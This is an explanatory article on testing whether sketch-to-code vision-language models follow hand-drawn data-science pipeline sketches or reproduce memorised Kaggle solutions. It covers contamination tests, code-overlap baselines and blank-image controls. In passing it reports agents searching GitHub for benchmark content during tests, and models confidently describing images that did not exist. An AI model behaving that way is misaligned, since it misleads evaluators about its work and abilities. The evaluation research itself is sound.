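# Testing whether vision-language models that turn sketches into code follow the sketch or reproduce common pipelines

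## The task, the suspicion and the study that raised it

Sketch-to-code generation means producing a program from a drawing of what the program should do, such as a photographed whiteboard with boxes, arrows and a few scribbled words. Vision-language models (VLMs) do this. They take images and text as input and produce text, including code. Data scientists are natural users, because many plan an analysis on a whiteboard before they write it. But their programs closely resemble one another, and developers have trained the models on huge numbers of them. A model may therefore produce a correct program by following the drawing, by reproducing common code from its training data, or both.

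### From image to code

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on VLMs, describes three components. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, called visual tokens. In a common design it cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, converts each square into a list of numbers, and then adjusts each list in the light of all the others. A language model handles the text, and a connecting mechanism makes the visual tokens available to it. The language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word:

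p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

Here v stands for the visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ for the text tokens. At each step the model uses the image and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then selects one.

The image is thus only one influence on each token. The text so far is another, and the model's weights, the numbers set during training, determine how much each counts. Suppose the model has just written a line of Python that divides a table into two parts and must now fill in the size of the smaller part. If most notebooks in its training data continue with 0.2, then 0.2 is probable even without the whiteboard image. A ratio on the whiteboard can shift that probability a lot, a little or not at all, and the finished code doesn't show which happened. Vo lists this among the field's open problems, noting that output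 does not always reflect the image and that models may invent objects or attributes when the prompt is ambiguous or underspecified.

Most research on code from images concerns programs with a visible result. *Beyond NL2Code* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines direct generation as mapping an image and a text prompt to code that produces the requested visual artefact. It calls visual fidelity only the first layer of correctness, since a program can draw a convincing chart from the wrong data. *Sketch2Code* (Li, Zhang and Yang, 2024) collected 731 web-page sketches. A sketch of this kind shows the output, so an evaluator can compare the finished page with the drawing, although even a human expert can rarely build the page perfectly from the sketch alone. A pipeline sketch shows the structure of a computation, and notebooks that differ in many details can fit it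 equally well.

### What a pipeline sketch leaves open

A pipeline is an ordered series of data-processing steps. With the help of three data scientists, Lacroix, Precioso and colleagues (2026), in *Using Small Language Models to Reverse-Engineer Machine Learning Pipelines Structures*, merged two earlier classifications into six stages: collecting the data, preparing it, modelling, applying the trained model to new data, evaluating it and saving the results. People usually write such pipelines in Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine cells of code with cells of explanation.

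Lacroix and colleagues also note that training sets for code models contain the source code of millions of pipelines from GitHub, where programmers store code, and Kaggle, which hosts datasets and machine-learning competitions. The open training set documented in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) began with 3.6 million Kaggle notebooks. Basic cleaning removed 18%, and a filter for near-duplicates then removed 78%, leaving 580,000. The builders added the title and description of the associated Kaggle dataset to the top of 42% of the notebooks, and column names and four sample rows to a smaller share. In such files, the name of a dataset appears right next to the code that people usually write for it. These figures describe the training data of the StarCoder2 models, not of GPT-4o, the main model in the 2024 study, but they show how repetitive public notebooks are.

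The repetition matters because a sketch only partly specifies what the user wants. A box labelled "train model" specifies neither the library nor the algorithm's settings, so somebody has to choose them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define underspecification as leaving out essential requirements so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They wrote 60 plausible requirements for three text tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), put different subsets into the prompts, and checked which of the missing ones GPT-4o and two other models met anyway. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions.

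These guesses were unstable. Results for a given requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the prompt omitted the requirement as when it stated it. An update from one 2024 version of GPT-4o to the next also made the model 48% less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Yang and colleagues used no images, so their percentages do not carry over to sketches, but the instability probably does. An evaluator therefore has to measure what a model fills in separately for each model version and prompt.

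Suppose a user sketches a pipeline that loads a table of house prices, sets some rows aside for testing and fits a linear regression to the rest. The sketch does not give the proportions, and the vision-language model usually writes code that trains on 80% of the rows and tests on 20%. That 80/20 split is the model's *default*, the choice it makes most often when the input doesn't specify one. If the user writes "60/40" on the sketch to depart from the default, that ratio is a *deviation*. If the vision-language model's training data already included the house-price table, the exercise or published solutions to it, the test suffers from *contamination*.

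Users often need a model to fill gaps in a sketch from its training. *StarFlow* (Bechard, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar task, in which a VLM had to convert hand-drawn and digital diagrams of office workflows into a structured file for an automation platform. The diagram gives the order and logic of the steps, but the file also needs the platform's internal name for each component. GPT-4o scored 0.786 out of 1 on overall similarity to the correct workflow but only 0.317 on matching the components. A model that writes `create_user` where the platform has `create_a_user` gets no credit for that component. After further training on such workflows, a much smaller open model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, reached 0.957 and 0.934. Bechard and colleagues suggest that the additional training let such models memorise the names, which a drawing could not have supplied. Memory, meaning whatever patterns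 training has left in the weights, does harm when it replaces something the user drew.

### The 2024 study

Gomes, Aldrich and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Study of ML Sketches and Visual Code Assistants*, were the first to test data-science sketches with users in this way. They recruited 19 people with experience of Python and machine learning, 15 from universities and four from companies. Each participant received one of three five-part tasks, all built on well-known Kaggle datasets: predicting house prices, predicting who survived the Titanic, or recognising handwritten digits.

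| Part | House prices | Titanic | Digit recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | one CSV file | three CSV files | two CSV files |
| Transform | separate the target; train-test split | separate the target; encode variables | reshape the images |
| First plot | box plot | histogram | grid plot |
| Second plot | scatter plot | confusion matrix | line plot |
| Model | linear regression | random forest | convolutional neural network |

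The target is the column the model has to predict. A train-test split holds back some rows to test the trained model on data it has not seen. A confusion matrix counts right and wrong predictions for each class.

Participants explained their solution as if in a team meeting, drawing it on a whiteboard, on paper or on a tablet. They took between two and fifteen minutes, nine on average. The researchers then loaded a picture of the sketch into a code editor, where a one-button plug-in sent it to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading image-reading model at the time. The prompt described the model as an expert code generation system that would receive "an image representing a ML workflow". Its instructions were to return a list of steps, each with Python code and a short explanation, and it ended with "Create the code for the following diagram." The plug-in assembled the reply into a notebook, which participants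 corrected and completed.

That prompt doesn't identify the dataset, but the drawing often does, because data scientists write a lot on their sketches. Short text annotations were the most common element in every part of the task, appearing in 11 to 15 of the 19 sketches depending on the part. File and column names such as `train.csv` and `Sex` are both instructions to the program and hints about which famous exercise the user has in mind.

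Gomes and colleagues scored the notebooks on outline and instantiation accuracy. *Outline accuracy* is the share of the required high-level steps that appear in the notebook, however the code carries them out. *Instantiation accuracy* is the share of specific details, such as parameters and file names, that are right. A notebook that plots a histogram of the wrong column would get the step right but the detail wrong. GPT-4o's notebooks averaged 79% for outline and 36% for instantiation. The researchers later tested two competing models on the same sketches. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71% and 33%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 68% and 26%. The differences between the models were too small to be statistically significant with 19 sketches.

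Part of the gap between the two measures arises because the sketches nearly always contained the outline but often omitted details such as the name of the input file. The notebooks were still useful. The median finished solution had 40 lines, of which the participant had changed 19.5, and Gomes and colleagues conclude that sketching cut the code people had to write by about half. After editing, 11 of the 19 participants had solved the whole task, and three more had four of the five parts right.

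The scores have a weakness as evidence that the models read the sketches, because the automated judge never saw them. The judge, a language model that sometimes errs, received only the notebook, the task description and a list of true-or-false questions. Gomes and colleagues state their assumption that participants understood the task and drew it correctly, and they support it with audio recordings of the sketching sessions. The 79% therefore measures agreement with the task. A stock Titanic notebook reproduced from memory would also load files, encode `Sex` as a number and quite possibly fit a random forest, and it would earn credit for each. Conversely, a notebook that followed a participant's drawing could lose marks if the drawing departed from the task.

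The relation between drawing time and accuracy does not show whether GPT-4o followed the sketches or reproduced common pipelines. In a regression, each extra minute of sketching was associated with about 2.5 more percentage points of outline accuracy, but the association was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.105). The fitted line starts at 55.9% for zero minutes. Gomes and colleagues warn against concluding that "a completely blank sketch" would produce code, and take the figure to mean that very little drawing can yield a reasonable outline. One participant who sketched for less than four minutes got a notebook with 90% outline accuracy. That sketch may have packed all the steps into a few words, or a few words may have been enough for GPT-4o to produce the usual notebook for a familiar exercise.

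### The argument against memorisation

Gomes and colleagues raise the suspicion themselves, writing that GPT-4o was trained on much of the internet and may have seen very similar tasks and memorised the solutions. They reject this explanation because the model followed participants even when their choices departed from common practice. For example, participant P4 drew a 75/25 train-test split instead of the more common 80/20, and the generated code used 75/25. Participant P13 labelled the wrong variable as the target, and the code repeated the mistake.

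The reasoning is sound but limited. If the model had ignored the drawing and written its default, P4 would have got 80/20. Some information about the ratio very likely passed from the whiteboard into the code, although the strength of that inference depends on how rare 75/25 is. P13's case also suggests that the model used the sketch, since a stock solution would presumably have had the right target, and it raises the separate question of whether a user wants an error copied. But each example concerns a single element of a single notebook. A model can read a ratio off the whiteboard and still reproduce the plotting code, variable encoding and algorithm settings from common pipelines. Gomes and colleagues add that knowledge of common pipelines does not make the tool less useful, because real tasks share many elements. That is a fair defence of the tool, but it does not show where any particular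 line of code came from.

The opening illustration in Gomes and colleagues' paper shows the opposite behaviour. A participant with the Titanic task drew the loading of three CSV files, a histogram of age, the conversion of `Sex` into 0 and 1, a random forest and a confusion matrix. GPT-4o kept the steps in order, got the conversion right and separated the `Survived` column as the target. It also split the training data into training and test parts, which the paper lists as one of the inaccuracies. The participant had not drawn that split, and the task did not ask for it. Of the three tasks, only house prices includes one.

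GPT-4o most likely added the split because many public notebooks split the data just before the modelling step. It could also have based the split on the drawing, because a confusion matrix is most informative on rows that the classifier has not trained on. Either way, it added a standard step that nobody had drawn but did not override a drawn instruction, so this does not contradict the example of P4. Together, the two notebooks suggest that GPT-4o, under the same prompt, took one choice from the whiteboard and supplied another on its own.

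The team presented *An Exploratory Study of ML Sketches and Visual Code Assistants* (2025) at the International Conference on Software Engineering in Ottawa on 1 May 2025. That September, in *VisDocSketcher*, Gomes, Lo and colleagues (2025) reused the 19 participants' sketches and notebooks for the reverse task of drawing diagrams from code. They draw on the favourable half of the earlier evidence, citing the study as a demonstration that language models can interpret informal whiteboard sketches and produce executable code. The original study was more cautious about execution, and used an automated judge partly because notebooks generated from sketches are "virtually never fully functional".

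Any correct piece of output has three possible explanations. The model may have read the element from the sketch. It may have remembered it, in which case the same code would have appeared without the drawing. Or both may have contributed. For example, the model might read column names that make the standard Titanic notebook probable, then take the remaining steps from that notebook. It might also interpret a smudged "80" as 80 because that number usually appears there.

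Code that matches the sketch is stronger evidence that the model read it when the user drew something the model rarely writes from memory. In an invented example, a model whose sketch has the ratio erased writes 80/20 in 90 runs out of 100 and 75/25 in five, while a model that reads the ratio always copies it correctly. If the sketch and the code both have 80/20, the probability of that code is 1 if the model read the ratio and 0.9 if it relied on memory, so the evidence favours reading by only 1.1 to 1. If both have 75/25, the probabilities are 1 and 0.05, and the evidence favours reading by 20 to 1.

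Gomes and colleagues could not make this calculation because they never ran the model on a task without its sketch, did not plan deviations in advance, and did not count how often the code followed the deviations participants happened to draw.

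## Choosing tasks and checking whether the model has seen them

Gomes and colleagues chose exercises that most data scientists have met before, which made them easy to explain and draw, but this familiarity also makes it hard to tell what GPT-4o took from the drawings. An evaluator designing a new test can pick less familiar tasks and, before anyone draws a sketch, check how much the model has already learned about each one.

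### Three kinds of exposure

A model can bring three things from its training to a pipeline task. It may have memorised rows of the data, such as the name, ticket number and fare of a particular Titanic passenger. It may have memorised all or long stretches of a particular solution program. And it may have learned conventions, such as the 80/20 split, from thousands of programs. Removing any one notebook from the training data would leave such a convention in place.

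A model that can recite a dataset's rows can also supply the column names and the values each column takes, which code must match exactly. Suppose a Titanic sketch reads "sex → 0/1" and the program correctly converts the values `male` and `female` in a column called `Sex`. The model then earns credit for details that the sketch did not supply. The memorised rows themselves do little harm, because a pipeline program seldom contains data.

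*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and Caruana, 2024) distinguishes between knowledge, learning and memorisation of a dataset. *Knowledge* includes things like column names and permitted values. *Learning* means picking up the dataset's statistical patterns well enough to predict one value from the others. *Memorisation* means knowing more about individual rows than anyone could learn by sampling from the same population. Knowledge matters most for sketch-to-code, but memorisation is the easiest of the three to prove.

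Memorised solution code is a bigger threat, because it can supply a whole sequence of steps in the right order. A dataset name or two column names on the whiteboard may be enough for the model to recall it. The notebook would then score well on outline accuracy even if the model had read little else in the drawing.

Models use the same conventions on new datasets. A model asked to analyse a table that a hospital compiled last week will probably still write an 80/20 split, even though nobody has published a solution for that table. An evaluator can't treat conventions simply as cheating, because users rely on them to fill the gaps in a sketch.

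A model familiar with a task may still follow the sketch. GPT-4o, for example, followed participant P4's 75/25 split in a well-known Kaggle exercise. An evaluator can infer from exposure what the model could have written without the drawing, but not whether it did so.

### Testing for memorised data

Asking a model whether it has seen a dataset is a poor way to find out. Bordt and colleagues found that, in an ordinary chat, GPT-4 responded that it did not know the column names of FICO, a credit dataset that people can download only after registering. They then extracted the names with a prompt containing worked examples from other datasets, which showed the form of the answer but revealed nothing about FICO.

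In a larger study, also titled *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) applied four tests of verbatim memory to 11 datasets. The tests rely on the fact that most tables circulate as CSV files, which are plain text and can end up in training data. In the *header test*, the model sees the first rows of the file and has to continue it. In the *row-completion test*, it sees rows from a random position in the file and must produce the next row exactly. In the *feature-completion test*, it sees a whole row except for one nearly unique value, such as a passenger's name, and has to supply that value. A fourth test, for files whose rows are in random order, checks only the first token of the next row.

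Nobody can work out a passenger's ticket number from the passenger listed above, so a model that keeps getting such values right has almost certainly seen them. Wrong answers are only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the table, because it may have memorised values that the researcher's prompt fails to bring out.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave positive results for Titanic on the header, row-completion and feature-completion tests, so they had memorised rows throughout the table. The first-token test does not work on that file. For Adult, a census table used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and for California Housing, both models could reproduce the opening rows but showed no sign of having memorised random ones. The larger open models could mostly reproduce only the opening rows of Titanic, although Gemma 2 27B also completed random rows.

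Bordt and colleagues note that Jupyter notebooks often contain the first rows of a dataset. People tend to print them just after loading a file. A model that knows the top of a table but not the middle may have learned it from notebooks, in which case it has also seen code for analysing the table. The header test doesn't measure how much of that code the model retained, but it is arguably the most informative of the four tests for a sketch-to-code evaluation.

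The same study shows how memorisation affects results. The researchers gave GPT-4 twenty labelled examples from a table and asked it to predict the label of another row. They presented the data in four formats. The figures below give the share of correct predictions for each format, and for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, as a comparison.

| Format | Titanic | Adult |
|---|---|---|
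| Original | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Irrelevant digits changed, names and identifiers defaced | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Columns renamed, categories recoded, numbers rounded | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Columns called X1, X2 and so on, numbers standardised | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.86 |

On Titanic, GPT-4's score fell from 0.96 to 0.82 after changes that should not affect whether a passenger survived, so much of the original score must have come from recognising passengers. The lower score was still no worse than logistic regression's, so GPT-4 could do the task without recognising them. On Adult, where GPT-4 had memorised the opening rows, the same changes made no difference. The datasets that became public only after 2021 also showed no significant drop between the first three formats. These experiments tested prediction from tables in text form, so the percentages don't transfer to sketches,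 but the broader finding does. A model's performance on a dataset it has memorised can depend heavily on that memory or hardly at all.

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, ran the same four tests on six open models, most of them with 7 to 32 billion weights, and found almost no sign that the models had seen the two best-known tables, Titanic and Adult. On Titanic, no model correctly completed more than 12 of 250 rows or 13 of 250 missing values. On Adult, every model scored zero. The first-token scores look wrong as described. On iris, a small table of flower measurements, Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 rows correctly but scored 0 out of 250 on the first token of the next row. A correct row has to begin with a correct token, so these scores are best left aside.

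The researchers argue that recognising something is easier than reciting it, so these models could still have seen the Titanic dataset. To check, they used multiple-choice questions with five options. In *completion* questions, the model sees a row with about a fifth of its columns hidden and picks the missing values. In *existence* questions, it sees five complete rows and picks the one that occurs in the dataset. The researchers favoured rows with rare combinations of values, which a model is less likely to get right by picking something typical.

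This measure detected knowledge of the Titanic and Adult datasets in all six models in the final tally, of a table of credit-card defaults in five, and of iris in four. It gave no signal for four other public datasets or an artificial one.

A model "knew" a table here if it did significantly better than random guessing on the original data, which is how Silvestri and colleagues define contamination. That is a low bar, because someone who had never seen the Titanic table could guess that a first-class ticket cost more than a third-class one and so beat the one-in-five rate of random guessing. The researchers checked for this by altering each table. In one version they drew every column independently, which kept the values realistic but made the rows fictitious. The models still did fairly well on this version of Titanic, so part of their advantage came from knowing typical values. Their scores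 fell substantially when the researchers exchanged the values within columns or replaced names with codes. The models were evidently familiar with the table, even if they could not recite it, and that much familiarity is enough to fill in column names for a pipeline sketch.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a third way. They removed every row of one class, such as one of the three iris species, from the labelled examples they gave the model, then had it classify only rows of that class. An ordinary classifier cannot assign a label that is absent from its training examples, and all eight standard methods they tried scored zero. Opus 4.6 recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for the iris and breast-cancer tables, and to a large extent for a wine table and a bank table.

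Prior knowledge is much the more likely explanation for these scores, because they are near-perfect and the two tables are among the most reproduced in machine learning. Garnelo and Czarnecki go slightly too far in holding that such accuracy can come only from prior knowledge, since a model might infer that a class is missing because the new rows look unlike the examples, and then guess its number. The probe detects an association between measurements and labels, which a model can have without being able to recite a row.

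These results don't contradict each other, because any test of whether a model has seen the data gives a result for only one model, one dataset and one kind of question. GPT-4 recited Titanic rows and much smaller models could not, which fits the general finding that larger models memorise more. The smaller models could still pick the right values from a list, because a partial memory is enough for that. Silvestri and colleagues suggest that verbatim recall is the least sensitive test and multiple-choice completion the most sensitive. The result also depends on the model. GPT-4 reproduced random rows of a diabetes table, while none of the six open models beat chance on multiple-choice questions about it.

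A negative memorisation test does not prove that the data were absent from training. Silvestri and colleagues found no sign that a mushroom dataset had been memorised, although it dates from 1981 and has long been public. Bordt and colleagues found no sign that a version of GPT-4 with training data up to December 2023 had memorised Spaceship Titanic, an invented dataset that Kaggle released in 2022. The table and its many public notebooks were available before that cutoff. They may have been missing from the training data, or they may have appeared too rarely for the model to recite them.

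### Testing for memorised code

It is harder to tell whether a model has seen a piece of code than a piece of data, because code varies so little by chance. Two people working independently will both write `pd.read_csv("train.csv")` to load a file with that name. A line shared by the model's notebook and a public one therefore doesn't prove that the model has seen the public notebook, and the evaluator needs to know how much two independent solutions would share anyway.

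The contamination check in Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), *SWE Atlas*, a set of software-engineering tasks, had no such baseline. The researchers compared AI agents' successful solutions with the reference solutions, dividing the number of added lines the two shared by the number of distinct lines in both combined. On tasks that involved reorganising existing code, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On tasks that involved writing new tests, it was about 0.1. The researchers regard even 0.51 as inconsistent with verbatim copying, but grant that it doesn't rule out contamination. The comparison doesn't show whether 0.51 is high, because most of the reorganising tasks prescribed an interface for the new code. Solutions from a model that had never seen the reference would therefore overlap with it too, and nobody measured by how much.

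Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) did measure it in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. Their agent, a language model that can run code and edit files, worked on 30 Kaggle competitions. They compared every saved version of the agent's code with 1,350 real solutions to the same competitions, 924,750 pairs in total, and also compared the real solutions with one another.

The agent's files were much shorter than typical Kaggle notebooks, so a score based on everything in both files would have stayed low even if the agent had copied a fragment word for word. The researchers therefore used *containment*, the share of the smaller file's tokens that also occur in the other file. They flagged a pair if its containment and its longest shared passage both exceeded the 95th percentile for pairs of real solutions.

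The comparison flagged no pairs. Containment at the 95th percentile was 0.013 for the agent's code and 0.143 for the real solutions, and at the 99th percentile it was 0.020 and 0.453. The last figure suggests that some Kaggle participants copied from each other, which makes the baseline lenient, but a far stricter baseline would hardly have changed the result. This is good evidence against wholesale copying by these models on these competitions.

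This is no evidence that the agent avoids conventional solutions, and a second check in the same study suggests that it uses them. Brilliantov and colleagues converted the code into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and compared solutions to the same competition. By one measure, the typical similarity between the agent's code and a real solution was 0.77, slightly higher than the 0.74 between two real solutions. The agent's code scored lower than the real solutions only among the most similar pairs. It was thus about as conventional as the real solutions, without near-copies. In one competition, the agent used its own predictions for unlabelled data as extra training data, and it did so with two different language models. The researchers describe this as a technique from the Kaggle community. A search for copied text would not detect it.

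Copying is also hard to detect in sketch-to-code because independent solutions will overlap heavily. The finished notebooks in the 2024 study were short, and a good part of any such notebook consists of imports and standard calls. *From Pixel to Coding* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores code for reproducing scientific figures with CrystalBLEU, a measure that helps with this problem. It discards sequences that occur frequently in unrelated programs before comparing two texts. An evaluator could apply it to notebooks, with a baseline from several people who write code for the same sketch without looking anything up. Shared oddities, such as an unusual variable name or an unnecessary step, would then count for more than shared imports.

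All these comparisons require a collection of known solutions. *Perturbation sensitivity* does without one. The idea is that a model which has memorised a problem will do well on the familiar wording and suddenly fail when the wording changes, while a model that understands the problem will decline gradually. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested this on eight open code models and 19 collections of programming tasks. They made five increasingly altered versions of each input, by paraphrasing a description or by giving more and more variables random names. The alterations were small enough that a human reader would answer in the same way. The sensitivity S is the largest drop in average score from one version to the next:

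S = max (Pₖ − Pₖ₊₁)

Here P₀ is the score on the original input and P₁ to P₅ are the scores on the altered versions. For example, hypothetical scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.30 give a sensitivity of 0.50, because the score falls from 0.85 at P₂ to 0.35 at P₃.

Most models stayed below 0.4 on writing code from descriptions, but StarCoder reached about 0.8 on one collection, APPS. The researchers interpret this as possible memorisation, which can be checked here because they report that StarCoder's training data included APPS. The method therefore detected that exposure, but it missed another known exposure, to CodeContest, a collection in the study on which StarCoder did not stand out.

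Djiré and colleagues point out that a high sensitivity score is ambiguous, because a model may also fail on an altered problem if it never understood that kind of problem. Low scores are ambiguous too. Two collections that researchers had long suspected of leaking into training data, one of software bugs and one of security flaws, had unexpectedly low sensitivity. This could mean that models have learned the general skill, but Djiré and colleagues also suggest that a model trained on the same item very many times may learn to tolerate small changes to it without understanding anything more general.

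That possibility is a particular concern for Kaggle exercises, because public Kaggle notebooks are highly repetitive, as the near-duplicates in The Stack v2 showed. A model trained on hundreds of variants of the Titanic notebook may well reproduce it even when the prompt is reworded or the sketch is redrawn. Perturbation sensitivity is then least reliable on the tasks that people use most, and a low score on them is not good evidence that the model hasn't memorized the solution.

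### Fresh, renamed and rewritten tasks

No test can prove that a model has never seen a task, so evaluators often change the task instead. The most thorough change is to use data that did not exist or was unpublished when the model's training ended. The model can't have memorised the rows or a published solution, but it can still follow common conventions. That can be an advantage, because if the model writes a standard step that contradicts the sketch, the cause can't be a memorised solution to that task.

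Fresh data are most useful when compared with familiar data of the same kind. Bordt and colleagues compared Adult with ACS Income, a table that other researchers had built from newer census data to resemble Adult. An evaluator could draw the same pipeline for both tables and check whether the model writes better notebooks for the familiar one. If the two tables are equally difficult, the difference in notebook quality estimates how much familiarity with the dataset helps.

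However, a task doesn't stay new. Spaceship Titanic was new in 2022 but is now a public exercise with public notebooks. A task can also leak during the test if the model has internet access. Raghavendra and colleagues checked for this and found that agents had searched for content from GitHub in four trials. All four trials failed. Evaluators can prevent this kind of leak by disconnecting the model from the internet.

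An easier option is to replace "Titanic" and its column names with neutral terms, which removes the most obvious trigger for memorised code. (The next section uses the same step as an experimental control.) But if the model also receives the data file, the dataset is still recognisable from its Edwardian names, three ticket classes and yes-or-no outcome. In Bordt and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's score on Titanic fell 14 points when they altered the values and defaced the names, even though the prompt still identified the dataset. The score fell only another two points when they removed that identification and renamed the columns, among other changes.

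Niu, Han and colleagues (2026) went further in *Dashboard2Code* and rewrote the code itself. The models they tested had to explore an interactive dashboard (a page of linked charts and controls) and write a program that reproduces it. Of the benchmark's 180 dashboards, 58 come from a public collection of examples. A language model rewrote the original programs for these 58 under instructions to remove references to standard datasets such as Iris and Titanic. For example, "Iris Dataset" became "Botanical Dimensions Analysis".

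The researchers then measured how much of the original text remained. They divided the number of five-token sequences that a program shared with its rewritten version by the number of distinct sequences across the two. The result was 0.17, compared with 0.01 for randomly paired programs. A comparison of meaning also showed that the rewritten programs were much closer to their originals than to random ones, and Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the underlying logic survived. They wanted to preserve it because the dashboards still had to work. But a model that has learned how such dashboards usually operate can still use that knowledge. Rewriting protects against recitation of a particular file, but the claim that it turns the benchmark into a test of generalisation is too strong.

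Models from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families wrote the other 122 dashboards, and the researchers then evaluated models from the same three families. Using several generators reduces the influence of any single one, as Niu and colleagues note. But a program written by a language model probably contains many of that model's defaults, so a related model could match the reference by writing what it would have written without the sketch. People should therefore decide what the pipelines contain when the test is whether models follow sketches.

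Chen and colleagues' benchmark, FigCodeBench, changes details of each example instead of rewriting all of it. It contains 6,194 pairs of figures and programs in Python, Matlab, R and LaTeX, drawn from scientific papers, software galleries and public repositories. For each original, the researchers created two variants by altering attributes such as the axes, colours, legend, annotations or fonts, partly automatically and partly by hand. The figure changes along with the program, so a model that reproduces the original program will get the altered attribute wrong.

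This makes the altered attribute informative but leaves the rest of the figure as exposed to memorisation as before. A memorised script would still reproduce most of a scatter plot with a new colour scheme. In a pipeline, changing the plot title would be the equivalent of changing the colour. Changing the order of the steps, the split ratio or the algorithm would test more, because these determine what the program computes.

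### The three Kaggle exercises

Outside tests give very strong evidence that language models have seen the Titanic table. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced rows from throughout the table, and open models far less capable than today's leading models recognised its contents. The 2024 study used GPT-4o, which these tests did not cover. But Bordt and colleagues got much the same results from several versions of GPT-4, and it would be surprising if the next model from the same company had not been trained on the table. An evaluator should assume that any current model has learned the columns and the usual solution.

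It is less clear whether models have seen the data in a house-price task, because several house-price tables are in circulation. The "Housing" table in Bordt and colleagues' study is California Housing, so its results apply to a Kaggle exercise only if the exercise uses that file. Running the header and row-completion tests on the exact file shows at least whether a model can recite it. The software is public, and the tests need few queries compared with the prediction experiments.

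Digit recognition is poorly suited to these tests. In the usual Kaggle version, each row holds the 784 grey values of one small image, most of them zero. A model could get long stretches of a row right by writing zeros, but reproducing a whole row exactly would take exceptional memory. It makes more sense to test what the model knows about the dataset, such as whether it gives the right image size and column names when neither the sketch nor the prompt contains them. Comparing the model's code with public code may be even more informative, provided that the comparison leaves out the lines that every digit-recognition program needs.

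Each of the three exercises called for a type of model that is an ordinary choice for its problem, such as a random forest for Titanic. A participant who drew the task correctly therefore drew roughly what a vision-language model would have guessed without seeing the sketch. Replacing the Titanic table with unpublished hospital records would rule out recall of the passenger data and published notebooks, but a random forest followed by a confusion matrix would still be a common way to finish the analysis.

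## Removing the sketch and the clues in the prompt

An evaluator can remove the sketch, or replace it with a sketch of something else, to find out which steps a model would write without seeing them drawn. The prompt's wording stays the same and may be enough to suggest the program, so the evaluator also needs to repeat the test with names in the prompt that don't hint at it.

### A blank image

In a *blank-image control*, the evaluator runs the model on a task with the sketch, then again with an empty white image of the same size, keeping the prompt, model version and settings the same. The evaluator checks both notebooks against the same list of pipeline elements and repeats each condition several times because a model's answers vary.

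Comparing the notebooks element by element helps show which parts came from the sketch. Suppose a sketch shows a box plot, a train-test split and a linear regression. If the blank-image notebooks nearly always contain the split and the regression but never the box plot, the sketch almost certainly supplied the box plot. The split and the regression could have come from the sketch too, but the model also produces them without it.

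If the model scores near zero with a blank image, it needs the sketch to solve the task, although it may need only a few of the words in it. If the scores with and without the sketch are equal, the model could have managed without the sketch but may have read it anyway. A higher score with the blank image suggests that the sketch misled the model, in which case the model did use it. If the model refuses or asks for the missing drawing, the evaluator should record that separately from faulty code, because a refusal doesn't show what the model would have written.

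Tests that blank out the image and tests that remove it can give opposite results. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), models had to choose an action from a picture of a road. When a grey rectangle replaced the picture, a small model called SmolVLM chose the same action as before on 90% of frames. When the image was removed, it chose a different action on 90% of frames. An evaluator who ran only the second test would have concluded that SmolVLM relied heavily on what the picture showed. Some models don't accept a prompt without an image, so the "no-image" condition in *Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses a black picture.

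The road experiment also shows why repeat runs matter. Kimi K3, a much larger model, chose a different action on 77% of frames when the image was blank, which looks like a strong effect. But it also contradicted itself on 79% of frames when it received the identical picture twice. A simple correction is to subtract one from the other:

effect of the image = share of answers that change with a blank image − share that change with the same image

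This gives −0.02 for Kimi K3, or no detectable effect. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which rarely contradicted itself, it gives 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58.

The evaluator shouldn't tell the model that the image is missing, because the test can then underestimate how much the model can do without it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 questions from three image benchmarks without the images. They compared the original prompt with one that also said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks with the second prompt.

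An evaluator can't rely on the model's own account of what it saw either. Asadi and colleagues also sent models 200 questions about images that did not exist. In more than 60% of cases on average, the leading models of late 2025 described visual details without expressing any doubt. Instructing the models to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. A reference to an arrow in the diagram, in the explanation of a step in a generated notebook, is therefore not evidence that the model looked at the arrow.

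### The wrong sketch

A blank image differs from a sketch in so many ways that a model may react merely to the presence of a drawing. MiniCPM-V 4.5, another model in the road experiment, changed its action on every frame when the image was blank, so its image dependence by the formula above was 1.00, the maximum. But when the image was replaced with a different road scene, its action changed on only 1.4% of frames. The model could evidently tell a road from a blank image, but it made little use of what was on the road.

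A *mismatched-image control* detects this. The evaluator shuffles the sketches so that each prompt comes with a real sketch from another task. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) describes such a control for models that rated how concrete a word is or how easily it calls up a mental picture. The wrong photographs generally led to larger errors than a white image or no image. A mismatched image can therefore do harm, in which case the drop in score overstates how much the right image helps. The model's output is more informative than the size of the drop.

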